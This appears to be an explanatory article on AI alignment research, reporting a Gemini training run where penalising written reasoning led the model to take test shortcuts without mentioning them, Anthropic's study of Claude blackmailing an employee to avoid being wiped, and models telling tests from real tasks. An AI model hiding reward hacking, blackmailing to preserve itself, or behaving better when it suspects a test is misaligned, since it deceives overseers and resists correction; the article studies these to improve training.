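Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

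The signal was a score, and the way GRPO calculates advantages shows how such a score could have this effect. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. Each attempt gets 1 point if it passes the tests, and the penalty subtracts 1 point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, fails the tests | 0 | −0.5 |
| Honest attempt, passes | 1 | +0.5 |
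| Shortcut, discussed in the reasoning | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.5 |

Training reinforces a shortcut the model doesn't mention as strongly as an honest solution. When the model discusses the shortcut openly, training makes every token of that response less likely, including the code, so the penalty may prevent some shortcuts. But the model can avoid the penalty just as well by taking the shortcut and leaving out the sentence that reveals it.

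This side effect is especially harmful because it makes itself harder to detect. A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement. To find the others, the developer would have to separately check what the model did, for example by inspecting the program it wrote.

The same could happen with written feedback. If a critic reads a model's reasoning and objects to a remark such as "I could just return the expected output", a reviser may delete the remark and keep the code. Fine-tuning on that revision would teach the model to hide the shortcut. Critiquing the code itself would avoid this if the critic can recognise the shortcut there.

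Google DeepMind's alignment team had been studying this risk before the October account. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the team wrote that models tend to reason in understandable language because they learned from human text. The team had also developed a framework for judging when developers can train on the reasoning without the risk of making it harder to understand.

### Training on the test

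The third case, also from Anthropic, began with a fictional dilemma. An AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the agent wiped. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this behavior to compare kinds of training. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training text was collected before the test was published and so could not have described it. Their main measure averages results from three scenarios, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

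The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, had Claude respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing unethical. Training on these demonstrations reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%.

Next, they generated the answers with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed the instructions before training, as in context distillation. The answers now included reasons why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them reduced the rate of misaligned actions to about 3%.

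In the most efficient dataset, users faced the dilemmas instead of the AI. A user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked Claude for advice.

| Additional training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
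| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final revision | – | 19% |

The last row is the most relevant to written feedback. Claude produced the advice by drafting an answer, reviewing it against the relevant section of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and rewriting it. This is essentially the revision step from constitutional AI. Without the review and rewrite, the data hardly helped, even though the model that wrote the first drafts had already been instructed to follow the constitution.

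Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action it demonstrates. The results support this, but the better answers may also have differed in length, detail or tone. An experiment that varied only the reasons would be more convincing.

### A lesson that did not spread

The researchers also used an automated audit, in which one model tests another in many simulated situations and a judge scores the results. Training on the dilemmas improved scores on the original test but not on the audit. The model trained on advice had the audit's best overall score for misaligned behavior.

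Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training data. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the experiments with Sonnet 4.

This failure is the reverse of overgeneralisation. Someone who asks for no emojis in emails to their boss wants a narrow change, while a company that trains a model not to blackmail Kyle wants it to avoid other abuses too. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test reasonable for a truly narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. For a broader problem, it is risky because the test no longer reveals the problem, even though most of it remains.

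They trace the blackmail to gaps in earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one version of the research-sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The model seems to have learned safe behavior partly as the way a character called Claude acts in a chat.

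Two further experiments fit this explanation:

- Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to conversations about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster during training.
- They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail.

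The documents work much like those about Ducky, the fictional rubber duck, except that here the developers wanted the link between traits. They hoped that later training on a few of Claude's traits would bring out the rest of its character. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning.

Another result comes from the reverse of inoculation prompting. Training on ethical answers reduced misaligned actions more when the training prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals than when it didn't. This makes sense if training has the largest effect on answers that the prompt makes unlikely.

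These methods have not solved the general problem. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect them to stop a model from learning reward hacking if its training tasks encourage it, and they write that fully aligning a frontier model will also require other methods. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar dilemmas, and later models may have read about the test, so these scores are weaker evidence than the results for Sonnet 4.

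### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test how a released model behaves, but they can't retrain it with one part of its data left out. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.8 for Anthropic and found no spontaneous attempts to undermine AI safety research. The model behaved much like Opus 4.7 in this respect. This result doesn't confirm or refute the claim about business training, because that claim was about dishonesty.

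The institute also found that Opus 4.8 could tell real tasks from artificial copies 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. If a model behaves better when it shows signs of recognizing a test, some of the apparent gain in honesty might not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic suppressed these signs inside the model and saw only modest changes in behavior, which is somewhat reassuring. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that some of the company's reassurances are stronger than its evidence supports, and that the company paid too little attention to the model's weaker resistance to attacks on computer use.

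Google published a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant. Researchers can't rerun Google's accident, but they could add a similar penalty to the training of an open model and count how often it takes shortcuts without mentioning them.

Kutasov and colleagues' findings are the easiest to test elsewhere, because they describe how they made the advice data and include the instructions they used for the dilemmas. They warn that the results may depend on Anthropic's models and training methods. The business training is the hardest to check, because outsiders don't have the tasks or the scoring rules. Even a sample of the data might help, since most of the datasets Ye and colleagues found had the same side effect on several small models. If the business data also affected different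 models in the same way, outsiders could train an open model on the sample and look for the dishonesty.
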